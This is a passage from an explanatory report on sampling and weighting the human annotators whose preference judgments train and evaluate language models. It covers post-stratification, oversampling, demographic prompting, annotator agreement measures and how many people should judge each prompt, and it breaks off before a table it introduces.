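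A fixed tolerance is also much looser for small groups than for large ones. An error of 5 percentage points is modest for a group that should make up half of the sample, but a group with a target of 4% could be absent and still count as balanced. Zhang and colleagues report the shares they achieved but not the targets, so users of the dataset cannot calculate how far each group is from its target.

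### Keeping everyone and weighting them

Weighting matches a sample to a population without discarding data. A post-stratification weight is a group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample, so a group that is half as large as it should be gets a weight of 2. To estimate an average, one multiplies each person's answer by their weight, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the weights.

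Community Alignment's Indian pool was about 69% men. If we treat the rest as women for simplicity and set a target of 50% each, the weights are 0.50/0.69, or about 0.72, for men and 0.50/0.31, or about 1.61, for women. If 60% of the men and 40% of the women preferred a secular reply, the share preferring it would be 54% before weighting and 50% after.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. About 370 women now account for half of the result, so any chance peculiarity in who they are has a larger effect. Survey researchers often express this loss as an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would give an equally precise estimate. The usual approximation comes from the statistician Leslie Kish:

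effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the Indian pool, this gives about 1,020, so weighting the 1,192 people by gender reduces precision about as much as losing 172 of them at random.

By this measure, weighting is better than selecting a subset of 775. On an evenly split question, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) would be about 1.6 points with weights and 1.8 points with the subset. The weights also correct the gender shares completely, while the subset is still 53.9% men. But the comparison somewhat favors weighting, because the subset also matches age and ethnicity, and weighting on those traits too would reduce the effective sample size further.

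If developers weight on several traits and give each combination its own weight, some weights would be based on only one or two people. A common alternative is raking, which adjusts the weights to match the population on gender, then age, then ethnicity, and repeats the cycle until all three match at the same time. Like separate quotas, raking matches the totals for each trait but can leave the combinations wrong. In the earlier example of younger women and older men, raking would change nothing because the gender and age totals are already correct. Weighting also cannot represent a combination that is missing from the sample.

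A balanced subset is easier to use than weights, since it works with any training method and counts everyone in it equally. Both methods balance people, but reward models are trained on comparisons. Community Alignment's most active annotator completed nearly ten times as many conversations as the median one. If a developer trains on every comparison equally, that person has far more influence than a typical annotator, even in a balanced subset. Dividing each person's weight by the number of comparisons they made can correct this, but it makes the weights more unequal and reduces precision somewhat.

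### PAIR: copying judgments from small groups

Surveys use weights to estimate averages, but preference data are also used to train models. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested a simple way to carry weights over into training. Their method, population-aligned instance replication (PAIR), copies the judgments of people from under-represented groups.

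PAIR calculates post-stratification weights, multiplies them all by the same number, and rounds each result to a whole number. A judgment with a final weight of 3 appears three times in the training data.

Suppose a population is half type A and half type B, but six As and three Bs have judged each item. The As make up two-thirds of the annotators, so their weight is 0.5/0.667, or 0.75, and the Bs' weight is 0.5/0.333, or 1.5. Multiplying both weights by 4/3 gives 1 and 2. PAIR therefore adds one copy of each B judgment, which gives each item six judgments from each type.

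Rounding the weights can leave some of the imbalance. In the Indian pool, a woman's weight is about 2.2 times a man's. If PAIR counted men once and women twice, men would still make up about 53% of the data. Counting men four times and women nine times would make the shares nearly equal, but would mean training on several times as much data.

Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR on 3,000 tweets. In an earlier study, 15 people had judged whether each tweet was offensive and whether it was hate speech. The team kept 12 judgments per tweet and calculated the proportion of "yes" answers. They then simulated two types of annotator by shifting this proportion down for type A and up by the same amount for type B. If half of the real annotators had called a tweet offensive, a 20-point shift meant that type A would call it offensive 30% of the time and type B 70%. The researchers tried shifts from 5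 to 30 points.

For each difference, they created four datasets. One was representative, with six As and six Bs per tweet. Two were unbalanced, one with six As and three Bs and the other with nine As and three Bs. They made the fourth by applying PAIR to the dataset with six As and three Bs. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model often used to classify text, on each dataset and tested it on 500 other tweets.

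The main measure was calibration, or how closely the model's predicted probability for a tweet matched the proportion of the original annotators who had said "yes". For offensive language, models trained on unbalanced data became less well calibrated as the two types of annotators differed more. With PAIR, calibration stayed close to the level of models trained on representative data. There was no clear difference in F1, a standard measure of whether the model's final yes-or-no answers are right. This is plausible, because a shift in the predicted probability from 80% to 65% leaves the answer at "yes", so a developer who checked only the final answers would miss the effect of an unbalanced pool.

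PAIR did not help with hate speech. Over much of the range, the models trained on representative data were less well calibrated than the others. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of hate speech, which accounted for 16.7% of judgments, and to the design of their simulation. For example, if none of the original annotators considered a tweet hateful, a difference of 20 points means that type B calls it hateful 20% of the time, but type A stays at 0% because the rate can't be negative. A representative dataset then has 10% "yes" answers for this tweet, while one with nine As and three Bs has 5%, which is closer to the original 0%. The simulation therefore favors unbalanced data on such extreme cases. On tweets that had divided the original annotators fairly evenly, where this problem doesn't arise, PAIR improved calibration for both offensive language and hate speech.

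The experiment shows that copying can work under favourable conditions. The two types fully accounted for the simulated disagreement, and the researchers knew everyone's type. In practice, weights reduce bias only if the chosen traits relate to people's judgments, and annotators don't always describe themselves accurately. The experiment also involved classifying single tweets, so it is uncertain how well PAIR would work on preference comparisons.

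Copying judgments also adds no new opinions. If six judgments count once and three count twice, the file contains 12 judgments, but by Kish's formula the effective sample size is 8. If one of the three Bs misread the tweet, that error counts twice.

### Where Community Alignment missed its targets

All of these methods depend on knowing the population's makeup. For age, gender and education, Zhang and colleagues took each country's generative AI users as their target population. They had no figures on these users' ethnicity, so they used the census or the best alternative for the whole population. Their target therefore mixes two populations. A survey of all adults in India would need different age targets, since AI users may well be younger than the population as a whole.

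Older people were hard to recruit and to keep. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the annotation software that they needed live help by video call, and their work was often late or incomplete. This is a particular problem for a dataset about AI, because the older people who persevered may be more comfortable with technology than others their age. Giving them more weight would not add the views of those who gave up. Gender was also hard to balance, because the company could usually invite the right mix of men and women, but they did not take up the work at equal rates.

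Official data on ethnicity are limited or non-existent in France, Italy and India, so Zhang and colleagues used substitutes. In France, they distinguished immigrants from non-immigrants, and in Italy, Italians from foreign nationals. In India, they used the categories Indo-Aryan, Dravidian and other, which are based on language families. These substitutes can hide important differences. A French-born daughter of Algerian immigrants and a woman whose family has lived in Brittany for centuries both count as non-immigrants, and the Indian categories don't show caste or religion.

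Zhang and colleagues also wanted to balance education, but it was the hardest trait to match and they gave up. Paid annotators tend to be well educated, and requiring some English made it harder to find people with less schooling. In the American subset, 76.5% of people had completed post-secondary education, almost the same as in the full pool. But in India, balancing the other traits raised the share of people with at most a secondary education from 14.9% of the pool to 22.5% of the subset.

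Balancing a pool on some traits can leave others almost unchanged. Zhang and colleagues asked about political views but did not match on them. In the United States, 16.8% of the pool described themselves as somewhat or very right-leaning and 32.8% as left-leaning, compared with 14.5% and 33.7% in the balanced subset. The fall on the right amounts to about eight people and may well be chance, since the figure is 17.9% in a smaller balanced subset of people who had completed at least ten conversations. The larger problem is that people on the left outnumber those on the right by about two to one in both the pool and the main subset, which someone who read only that the data were balanced could easily miss.

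### Small groups and oversampling

Even a proportional sample can include too few members of a small group to estimate their opinions precisely. Asian Americans make up 6.9% of Community Alignment's American subset, or about 24 of its 350 people. If opinion among them is evenly split, the standard error is the square root of 0.25/24, or about 10 points. A result of 50% would be compatible with a true figure from about 30% to 70%. The full pool had about 62 Asian Americans, so selecting the subset made this problem worse.

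To bring the standard error down to 5 points, a developer needs about 100 people from the group. Proportional sampling would require recruiting about 1,450 Americans to get them. The alternative is to oversample, which means recruiting more people from a small group than its share of the population would provide. DICES did something similar by aiming for equal numbers in its twelve groups.

Suppose a developer recruits 100 Asian Americans and 250 other people from a country where Asian Americans make up 7% of the population. Compared with a proportional sample of the same size, the standard error for Asian Americans falls from 10 points to 5. National estimates need weights of about 0.24 for Asian Americans and 1.30 for everyone else, which reduce the effective sample size from 350 to about 285 and raise the national standard error only from 2.7 to 3.0 points. This trade-off is worthwhile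 for anyone interested in the smaller group, but only if developers apply the weights when they want a national result. If they train on the raw data, Asian Americans will have about four times their proportional influence.

Proportional sampling is the better choice if the only aim is a precise national average and opinions vary about as much in one group as in another. Oversampling is worthwhile when a developer also wants to know what a small group prefers, or to check that a model serves it well. Deciding which groups to oversample is harder, because each extra place given to one group leaves fewer for everyone else.

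*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) expresses this choice as a formula. It covers a project that can afford human judgments for only some comparisons and uses a model's guesses for the rest. The guesses are more accurate for some people than for others, so the developer has to decide whose real choices to collect.

Welfare-aware preference acquisition gives each person a score for how accurately the data represent their preferences. The score is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels. If the model gives a 70% chance to the answer the person prefers, the squared error is 0.3², or 0.09. Asking the person reduces that error to zero. Before anyone is asked, the method estimates the error by comparing the model's prediction with those of three other models.

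It then ranks the possible questions by multiplying three numbers:

value of asking = expected reduction in error × person's weight × (person's current score + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

The developer can favour a group by raising its members' weight, for example to twice that of others. The last factor raises the priority of people whom the data currently represent badly. When ρ is 1, this factor is always 1 and has no effect. When ρ is −5, the same reduction in error counts about 1.8 times as much for someone with a score of 0.77 as for someone with 0.90. After each question, the method updates that person's score and repeats the selection.

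Ding and colleagues tested the method on collections of invented people with artificial preferences, and on answers to real opinion surveys. They already had all the answers, so they simulated asking for them by revealing 20%. Their priority group was a randomly chosen tenth of the people. The table gives scores out of 100 for the collection of invented people from Africa.

| How the revealed 20% were chosen | Everyone | Worst-represented tenth | Priority group |
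|---|---|---|---|
| No answers revealed | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| By the method, with equal weights and ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| By the method, with double weight for the priority group and ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Favouring the priority group raised its score by 4 points and lowered everyone else's only slightly. Other people's scores fell more without the extra help for badly represented people. With ρ at 1, doubling the group's weight raised its score by 9 to 10 points across the four main collections, but the group, a tenth of the people, then received more than a third of the questions. Setting ρ to −5 restored 1.2 to 1.5 points to the worst-represented tenth.

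These figures measure the accuracy of the training data. When Ding and colleagues trained models on that data, most of the difference between priorities disappeared. In the two collections where they compared four settings of the weights and ρ, the trained models' scores for any group differed by at most 0.13 points. Choosing questions by the method instead of at random made a difference of at least 0.37 points.

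This might not hold for real minorities. People in a randomly chosen tenth share no particular preferences, so extra answers from some of them reveal little about the others. If members of a religious minority share preferences that the model guesses badly, each extra answer could improve its predictions for the whole group, so oversampling them might matter more.

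## How much does it matter who the annotators are?

Balancing a pool of annotators can mean leaving many of them out. Zhang and colleagues excluded nearly half of Community Alignment's American annotators from their balanced subset. Whether balancing is worthwhile depends on how much the groups' choices differ and how uneven the original pool was.

### How far an unbalanced sample moves an average

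Suppose a population consists of two equal groups, and 55% of the first group and 45% of the second prefer answer A to answer B. Across the population, A and B are tied at 50%. If a developer draws 70% of the annotators from the first group and 30% from the second, A's estimated support becomes 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 45% = 52%. With two groups, the general rule is:

error in the average = (first group's share of the sample − its share of the population) × gap between the groups

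In this case, the error is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, the same as the typical chance error in a random sample of 625 people.

Group membership explains very little of the variation in individual choices in this example. If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as 0, the choices have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average is 0.05 away from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.05² = 0.0025, or 1% of the total. Someone who guessed each person's choice from their group would be right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

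The effect is much larger when the groups disagree strongly. If 90% of one group and 10% of the other prefer A, group membership explains 64% of the variance, and the same 70/30 sample puts A's support at 66%. The effect can also be large when one group is almost missing from the sample. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other prefer A, group membership explains only 4% of the variance, but a 90/10 sample still moves A's average support from 50% to 58%.

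If opinion is closely divided and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, even a 2-point error can change which choice is kept, by turning 49% into 51%. Collecting more data from the same kind of pool doesn't reduce this error.

### PRISM's three case studies

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to look for such differences between real groups, starting with the subjects that people raised. Software sorted 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics, such as recipes, job searches and abortion. For each topic, the researchers estimated how the chance of raising it varied with gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth, after allowing for the type of conversation. Of these estimates, 11% were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people discussed elections and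 travel more than younger people, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region.

The groups still discussed many of the same topics. Among small clusters of very similar messages, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as random draws would be. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious people all asked whether God exists. Even people who asked the same question differed in which answers they preferred.

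When annotators write their own prompts, who they are partly determines which topics the dataset covers. A dataset with few older annotators will probably contain fewer conversations about elections. Fixed prompts, which Community Alignment used for some of its conversations, remove this effect.

Kirk and colleagues' second case study compared how groups ranked the 21 models. They used 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people who had completed equal numbers of each type of conversation, and ranked models by how often they outscored one another. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa. Rankings also varied with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not when people could talk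 about anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

Some of these moves may be due to chance. When the researchers drew 100 participants at random, the results were too noisy to clearly separate the top ten models. Only about 770 of PRISM's participants were outside the British and American samples, and they were spread over several regions, so a regional ranking may depend on little more than 100 people.

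In the third case study, a panel of participants picked one model for everybody. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew random panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the American sample. They also drew panels of 100 that contained only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over. Each panel chose the model its members had rated highest on average. The researchers then checked how well that model suited the whole sample and the people the restricted panels had left out. They did the same for Britain.

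Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that people liked less on average. In the United States, all-male panels served the whole sample worse than mixed panels of the same size, which were at least as likely to reach any given level of average satisfaction.

All-white panels seemed to serve the American sample as a whole better than representative panels did, but they left non-white participants worse off. One possible reason is that 100 people from the majority identify the majority's favourite more reliably than 100 people drawn from the whole population, and the majority dominates the overall average. A developer who looked only at that average would conclude that excluding non-white people had improved the result.

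These panels had to choose a single winner, so a small shift in ratings could change the outcome for everyone. Training on all annotators' comparisons is probably less sensitive to who the annotators are, because a small shift in their choices changes the reward model's scores only slightly.

### Differences between age groups

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a later and much larger study that compared model rankings across groups. In it, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. All three researchers work at Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that recruitment matters.

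Each HUMAINE participant chose a subject and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns, they said which model was better overall and on four narrower qualities, or declared a tie. Petrova and colleagues recruited similar numbers of people from each of 22 groups, defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. They extended the Bradley-Terry formula to allow for ties and for differences between groups, and weighted the results to match census figures.

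A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second among the younger group and tenth among the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, came first among older people in both countries.

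Ranks can exaggerate small differences. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in support could move one of them several places. Chance would also cause some movement in every group, but it should affect groups of similar size about equally, so the larger shift between age groups is probably real.

It is less clear that young and old participants disagreed about values. More than 70% of the conversations were requests for information, and participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons between the models on trust, ethics and safety. The age groups may have differed mainly in what they talked about or which style they liked.

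### From group averages to individuals

Two groups can have different averages even though many members of each are closer to the other group's average. Assuming that a group's average describes its individual members is called the ecological fallacy. For example, white annotators may be more likely to call African-American English toxic, but many don't.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether demographic information helps predict individual judgments, using 111,780 judgments by 5,002 Americans on whether online comments were toxic. The basic model had a shared part that read the comment and a separate final layer for each annotator, which learned that person's habits. A second version added a layer for each demographic group, so all women's judgments, for instance, passed through the same extra layer. A third version had the same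 extra layers but assigned people to groups at random.

The second version did not beat both of the others, which it should have done if demographic information had been useful. The three versions had F1 scores of 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 for women, and 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6 for men. None of the differences was statistically significant, whether the groups were based on gender, age, education or sexual orientation.

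However, all three versions had already learned from each annotator's own judgments. The experiment therefore showed that an annotator's demographic group added nothing detectable beyond their past judgments. It left open whether demographics help predict the judgments of people who gave no annotations, which is closer to what a developer needs when annotators represent a wider population.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested this in *Beyond Demographics*. They combined five datasets into one of 147,297 judgments, in which 2,614 Americans rated the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment of a text. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model, to predict each person's rating. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the person's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number for the person, or both.

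For annotators who had appeared in the training data, demographics improved the model's predictions slightly, and each annotator's identification number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the number made no substantial difference. For new annotators, demographics barely helped. The model had mainly used them to recognise individuals. For example, if only one annotator was a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identified her. For people with common combinations of traits, demographics gave no consistent gain.

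These results are evidence against large demographic gaps on most of the texts, since a model could have learned such gaps and used them to predict new people's choices. They are weaker evidence against small gaps. In the 55/45 example, even knowing both groups' preferences exactly would barely improve predictions of individual choices, but a sample with too many people from one group would still shift the average.

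An average over many texts can also hide large gaps on a few of them. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) looked for such gaps in four English-language datasets about hate speech, toxicity and offensiveness. Their statistical models included annotator traits, text features and interactions between the two, such as whether an annotator's age mattered more when a text contained many hateful words. The models also accounted for some annotators being harsher than others overall, and shrank small or uncertain effects toward zero.

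In the two datasets analysed whole, no annotator trait had a clear effect by itself, but some interactions did. In one dataset, hateful words raised older people's offensiveness ratings more than younger people's. In another, older people gave lower ratings than younger people among conservatives but higher ratings among liberals, so comparing age groups alone would have missed most of the difference.

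Maurer and colleagues also split the annotators of a third dataset into two random halves with similar demographics. Only about half of the clear effects appeared in both halves. A sample can therefore match the population on every recorded trait and still show patterns that a second matched sample would not. In the fourth dataset, the most consistent effects came from people's attitudes to the particular comment, such as whether the site should remove it. This is to be expected, because wanting a comment removed is almost the same as finding it toxic.

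Some researchers recommend spending more on texts that groups of annotators are likely to disagree about. For example, many women from different backgrounds should judge texts that contain slurs against women, while uncontroversial texts may need fewer annotators.

### Asking a model to answer for a group

A cheaper approach is to tell a language model to answer as, say, a college-educated Black woman would. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this with 23 open models on the politeness, intimacy and offensiveness judgments from Orlikowski and colleagues' 2025 collection. They compared the probabilities a model gave to the five possible ratings with the ratings given by members of the demographic group. A score of 1 meant a perfect match, and moving all the model's probability one point further from the group's ratings would lower the score by 0.25.

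Without a profile, the models' answers were closest to those of white and college-educated annotators. In models trained only to predict text, adding a profile brought answers closer to those of every group described. In models also trained to follow instructions, the kind people usually use, a profile brought answers closer to those of white people and men but further from those of women, Asian people and Black people. This pattern had exceptions, since profiles also brought answers closer to those of people with only a high-school education and further from those of people with graduate degrees.

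The harm was greatest for offensiveness. A Black profile lowered the match with Black annotators by 0.074, which is like moving about 30% of the answers one step in the wrong direction. Black annotators rated texts about 0.2 points above the average on the five-point scale, but the profile raised the models' ratings by about 0.3 points. Women's ratings were almost identical to the average, but a female profile still raised the models' ratings by about 0.16 points.

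More detailed profiles don't solve the problem. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the available traits on five tasks with five small open models. Agreement with human annotators was usually highest with one to three traits and was never highest with the full set. The comparison somewhat favours short profiles, because eight traits can form 56 sets of three but only one set of eight, so the best short profile has more chances to do well by luck. But often models did best with no profile. On politeness, four of the five models agreed most with people when they had no demographic information, and telling Llama the annotator's race lowered its weighted kappa from 0.35 to 0.25.

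*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) reports a more favourable result. In a test on toxic comments, a single model's estimate of a gender group's average judgment was about as accurate as the average of three to five people's own labels. But an average of so few labels is imprecise. If opinion is evenly split, the average of five random people has a typical error of 22 percentage points, compared with 5 for 100 people. Asking the model again would help much less than adding people, because its answers vary little and would mostly repeat the same error. A model's estimate may therefore be useful when a developer can afford only a few annotators per group, but it cannot show whether the group's actual views differ from that estimate. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that profiles cannot replace recruiting people from the groups concerned.

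### People with unusual opinions

Another option is to ignore demographics and predict each person's judgments from their own past ratings. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms, most of which do this, on 46 English-language datasets. They calculated how often each annotator's ratings differed from other people's ratings of the same text, then checked whether the algorithms made larger errors for annotators who disagreed with others more often.

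An increase of one standard deviation in disagreement was associated with an increase of 0.025 in average squared error, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible error. This is about 0.4 squared points on a five-point rating scale. The number of ratings a person had supplied made no significant difference. This gives some reason to doubt that PRISM's six conversations per person were too few for personalization, but Lowmanstone and colleagues studied ratings of short texts and did not test what happens when the same person supplies more data.

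People with rare opinions may be hard to predict because the algorithms learn mostly from everyone else. But careless annotators also disagree with others, and no algorithm can predict random clicks, so poor-quality data may explain some of the effect. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset builders who want accurate predictions should write guidelines that increase agreement, but that would defeat the purpose of a dataset about values.

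### The case for balancing

Balancing can make estimates more accurate even when groups differ only modestly. Suppose a pool of 1,000 people is split 70/30 between two groups that are the same size in the population. Dropping 400 people from the larger group raises the typical chance error on an evenly split question from 1.6 to 2.0 points, but it removes the error caused by the imbalance. The typical overall error therefore falls if the groups differ by more than about 6.5 points. Keeping everyone and weighting the two groups equally reduces the error if they differ by more than about 3.5 points. The 10-point gap that explained 1% of the variance is well above both thresholds.

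Overall averages are also a poor way to detect exclusion. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the population, and only 10% of its members prefer answer A, compared with 60% of everyone else. If the developer recruits nobody from that group, A's estimated support rises from 57.5% to 60%. The error looks minor, although 90% of the missing group prefer the other answer. Petrova and colleagues worry that such gaps could be self-reinforcing, with developers tuning models to please narrow, tech-savvy groups and serving other people less and less well.

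Developers rarely know in advance which prompts will divide which groups. The same annotators may judge travel plans, career advice and questions about abortion, and a balanced pool might matter only for the last of these. Recruiting more women to judge slurs against women is sensible because the connection is obvious, but a balanced pool offers some protection when the connection is harder to foresee.

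Fairness is also a reason to care who the annotators are, whatever the effect on the averages. People who dislike how a model behaves may accept it more readily if people like them had a proportionate say. They can check a table of annotators' traits much more easily than a statistician's assurance that leaving out people like them made little difference. Kirk and colleagues describe participation as a matter of justice, but they call it "thin" because the people who supply feedback don't usually share in the profits, and its effect depends on whether developers act on the feedback.

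The choice of traits also limits this argument. Zhang and colleagues did not match on political views, and their American subset is politically unbalanced, so a conservative would have little reason to find the procedure fair.

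## How many people should judge the same prompt?

Developers have to decide how many annotators should judge each prompt. With enough money for 30,000 judgments, they could show 30,000 prompts to one person each, or 300 prompts to 100 people each. The first option covers more of what users ask, while the second shows how people differ in their reactions to the same request.

### What a single annotator per prompt hides

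Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts, each with a secular and a religious reply. One person judges each prompt, and half of the choices go to the secular reply. This could mean that everyone agrees that 500 of the prompts call for a secular reply and the other 500 for a religious one, or that half of the population always prefers secular replies and the other half always prefers religious ones. The data would look the same in both cases, but the developer should respond differently. If everyone agrees, a single model can satisfy everybody by giving the kind of reply each prompt calls for. If the population is divided, any single reply will disappoint half of the users.

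A second annotator for each prompt is enough to tell these cases apart. Two people judging the same prompt would never disagree in the united population, and would disagree half the time in the divided one.

Anonymous identifiers can partly make up for a lack of overlap. If developers assign prompts at random and each person judges many of them, someone who nearly always picks the religious reply will stand out. This doesn't work well for PRISM, where a person who favoured religious replies may just have asked more religious questions. Even with random assignment, developers can't discover a disagreement specific to one prompt unless several people judge it. For example, people who have similar views on most subjects may still disagree about whether to lend money to an unreliable brother.

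### Why low agreement can be good data

Researchers often summarise agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For choices between categories, observed disagreement is the chance that two people who judged the same prompt chose differently. Expected disagreement is the chance that two choices drawn at random from the whole dataset differ. Alpha is 1 if people always agree about the same prompt, and 0 if they agree only as often as two randomly drawn choices would.

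Alpha doesn't require every annotator to judge every item, which makes it convenient for large datasets. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a test of whether a language model can stand in for human annotators when each person has labelled only a few items. In its simulations, good models passed most often when the test used alpha or a related measure, Fleiss' kappa, to measure agreement.

Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on data only if alpha is at least 0.8, and to draw only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.8. Those thresholds suit factual questions, but not a dataset about values. In the united population above, alpha is 1. In the divided one, observed and expected disagreement are both 50%, so alpha is 0, the same as if everyone had clicked at random, even though each person answered sincerely and consistently.

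Less extreme divisions also produce a low alpha. Suppose 70% of people prefer the secular reply on half of the prompts, and 30% prefer it on the other half. Two people judging the same prompt disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and two choices drawn at random from all prompts differ 50% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.42/0.50 = 0.16. If the prompts had split the same people 90–10 and 10–90, alpha would have been 0.64, which is still below Krippendorff's lower threshold. Alpha therefore depends on the prompts as well as the annotators, and a developer could raise it by removing controversial prompts.

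Having four candidate answers, as in Community Alignment, lowers alpha further. If the answers appear in random order, two choices picked at random will differ in position 75% of the time. Suppose that, on every prompt, 40% of people choose the most popular answer, 30% the next, then 20% and 10%. Two people judging the same prompt then disagree 70% of the time, so alpha is only 0.07, even though the public has a clear order of preference.

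To find out whether low agreement comes from careless work, developers need other evidence, such as attention tests or answers to the same question asked again some weeks later. Someone with a settled opinion should usually repeat their choice, while someone who clicked at random will often change it.

### What ten annotators can show

Zhang and colleagues collected at least ten judgments on each of Community Alignment's overlapping prompts. That is well above the usual three to five, but too few to measure how opinion divides on any one prompt. If six of ten people prefer the secular reply, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for small samples, runs from about 31% to 83%, so a clear majority of the population could prefer either reply.

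Ten people can also easily get the majority wrong. If 60% of the population prefers the secular reply, a random group of ten will favor the religious reply about 17% of the time and tie about 20% of the time. Comparing groups is even harder. If five women and five men judge a prompt on which women and men in the population are each evenly split, the standard error of the gap between them is about 32 percentage points.

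A margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way requires roughly 100 people per prompt, and a margin of 5 points requires nearly 400. In the survey that Zhang and colleagues commissioned from YouGov, 3,000 people in each country each saw 20 of the 60 prompts. About 1,000 people per country therefore judged each prompt, which gives a margin of about 3 points. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that 60 prompts are few for the many uses they wanted to cover.

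Ten judgments per prompt are much more useful for measuring average disagreement across many prompts. Ten people form 45 pairs, and in a 6–4 split, 24 of those pairs (53%) disagree. This figure is imprecise for a single prompt but right on average, so the errors tend to cancel out over many prompts. In the earlier population, where two randomly chosen people disagree 42% of the time, using 3,000 prompts with ten new annotators for each would estimate average disagreement with a standard error of only about 0.24 percentage points.

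The calculation has to use pairs of different people. Putting the observed 60% into the formula 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 gives 48%, which is too low because the formula also counts pairs that match a person with themselves, and those always agree. This error understates disagreement by a tenth with ten annotators and by half with two.

### Dividing 30,000 judgments

A developer who wants to know how often people prefer secular replies overall faces two sources of chance error. The prompts may be unusual, and so may the people who judge them. For N prompts with K annotators each, the variance of the overall average is:

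variance = (variance between prompts) / N + (average variance within prompts) / (N × K)

For example, in the population with 70–30 and 30–70 prompts, each prompt's true average is 0.2 away from the overall average of 0.5, so the variance between prompts is 0.2² = 0.04. The variance within each prompt is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The table shows the standard errors for different ways of allocating 30,000 judgments.

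| People per prompt (K) | Prompts (N) | Standard error of the overall average | Standard error for one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 0.29 points | No usable estimate |
| 2 | 15,000 | 0.31 points | 32 points |
| 10 | 3,000 | 0.45 points | 14 points |
| 100 | 300 | 1.2 points | 4.6 points |

Every row has the same total number of judgments, so the error from differences between people is also the same. Only the error from the choice of prompts changes. It is small with 3,000 prompts but makes up most of the total error with 300.

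One annotator per prompt is therefore the best choice for estimating the overall average, but this design cannot measure disagreement. Without overlap, the developer can't tell how much of the choices' total variance of 0.25 comes from the prompts and how much from the people, and so wouldn't know the values 0.04 and 0.21 that the formula requires.

The formula treats the prompts as a random sample of the requests that matter to the developer. If the developer cared only about 300 particular prompts, the first term would disappear, and having 100 people judge each of them would not reduce precision. The formula also assumes that the judgments are independent, meaning that once the effect of the prompt is accounted for, knowing one choice doesn't help predict another. This would be roughly true if 30,000 different people each made one choice, but real annotators make dozens.

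Developers can vary K across prompts. Suppose they collect one judgment on each of 20,000 prompts and ten on each of 1,000 others from the same source. If they give more weight to the more precise set, the standard error of the overall average is 0.32 points, barely worse than with no overlap. They can also estimate average disagreement with a standard error of about 0.4 points. A mixed design like this seems a good default for a general-purpose dataset, perhaps with a few prompts that hundreds of people judge if the exact split on them matters.

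### Why studies disagree about the best number

Most research on this trade-off is about evaluation, where researchers use human judgments to decide which of several models is best. The recommendations differ widely.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, recommend one annotator per item. They had professional translators mark errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, with three translators for each document. They then simulated many smaller studies by drawing from these ratings, and measured how often one study's statistically significant differences between systems would all point the same way in a repeat. They compared studies in which one translator rated each document with studies that had two translators per document but half as many documents.

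The translators' ratings show why covering more documents can help. For a single document, two translators' rankings of the systems had an average correlation of 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese, where 1 means the same order. Over all the documents that both had rated, the correlations rose to 0.69 and 0.85 because much of the disagreement about individual documents cancelled out. Riley and colleagues caution that other tasks may have different patterns of noise. People judging a reply about religion have no shared standard comparable to the translators' definition of an error.

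Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Forest vs Tree* by simulating judgments that resembled five real sets of labels. In their simulation, model A answers each item with the same mix of labels as the human population, and model B's answers contain some random noise. They varied the number of judgments from 100 to 50,000 and the number of people per item from 1 to 500, and checked when a statistical test could detect that A was better.

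The models' scores include accuracy, which is how often a model's most common answer matches the human majority, and total variation, which is how far the model's whole mix of answers is from the human mix. For each score, the table gives the smallest number of judgments that was enough and the number of people per item that worked best with that many judgments. In these runs, 30% of model B's mix of answers was noise.

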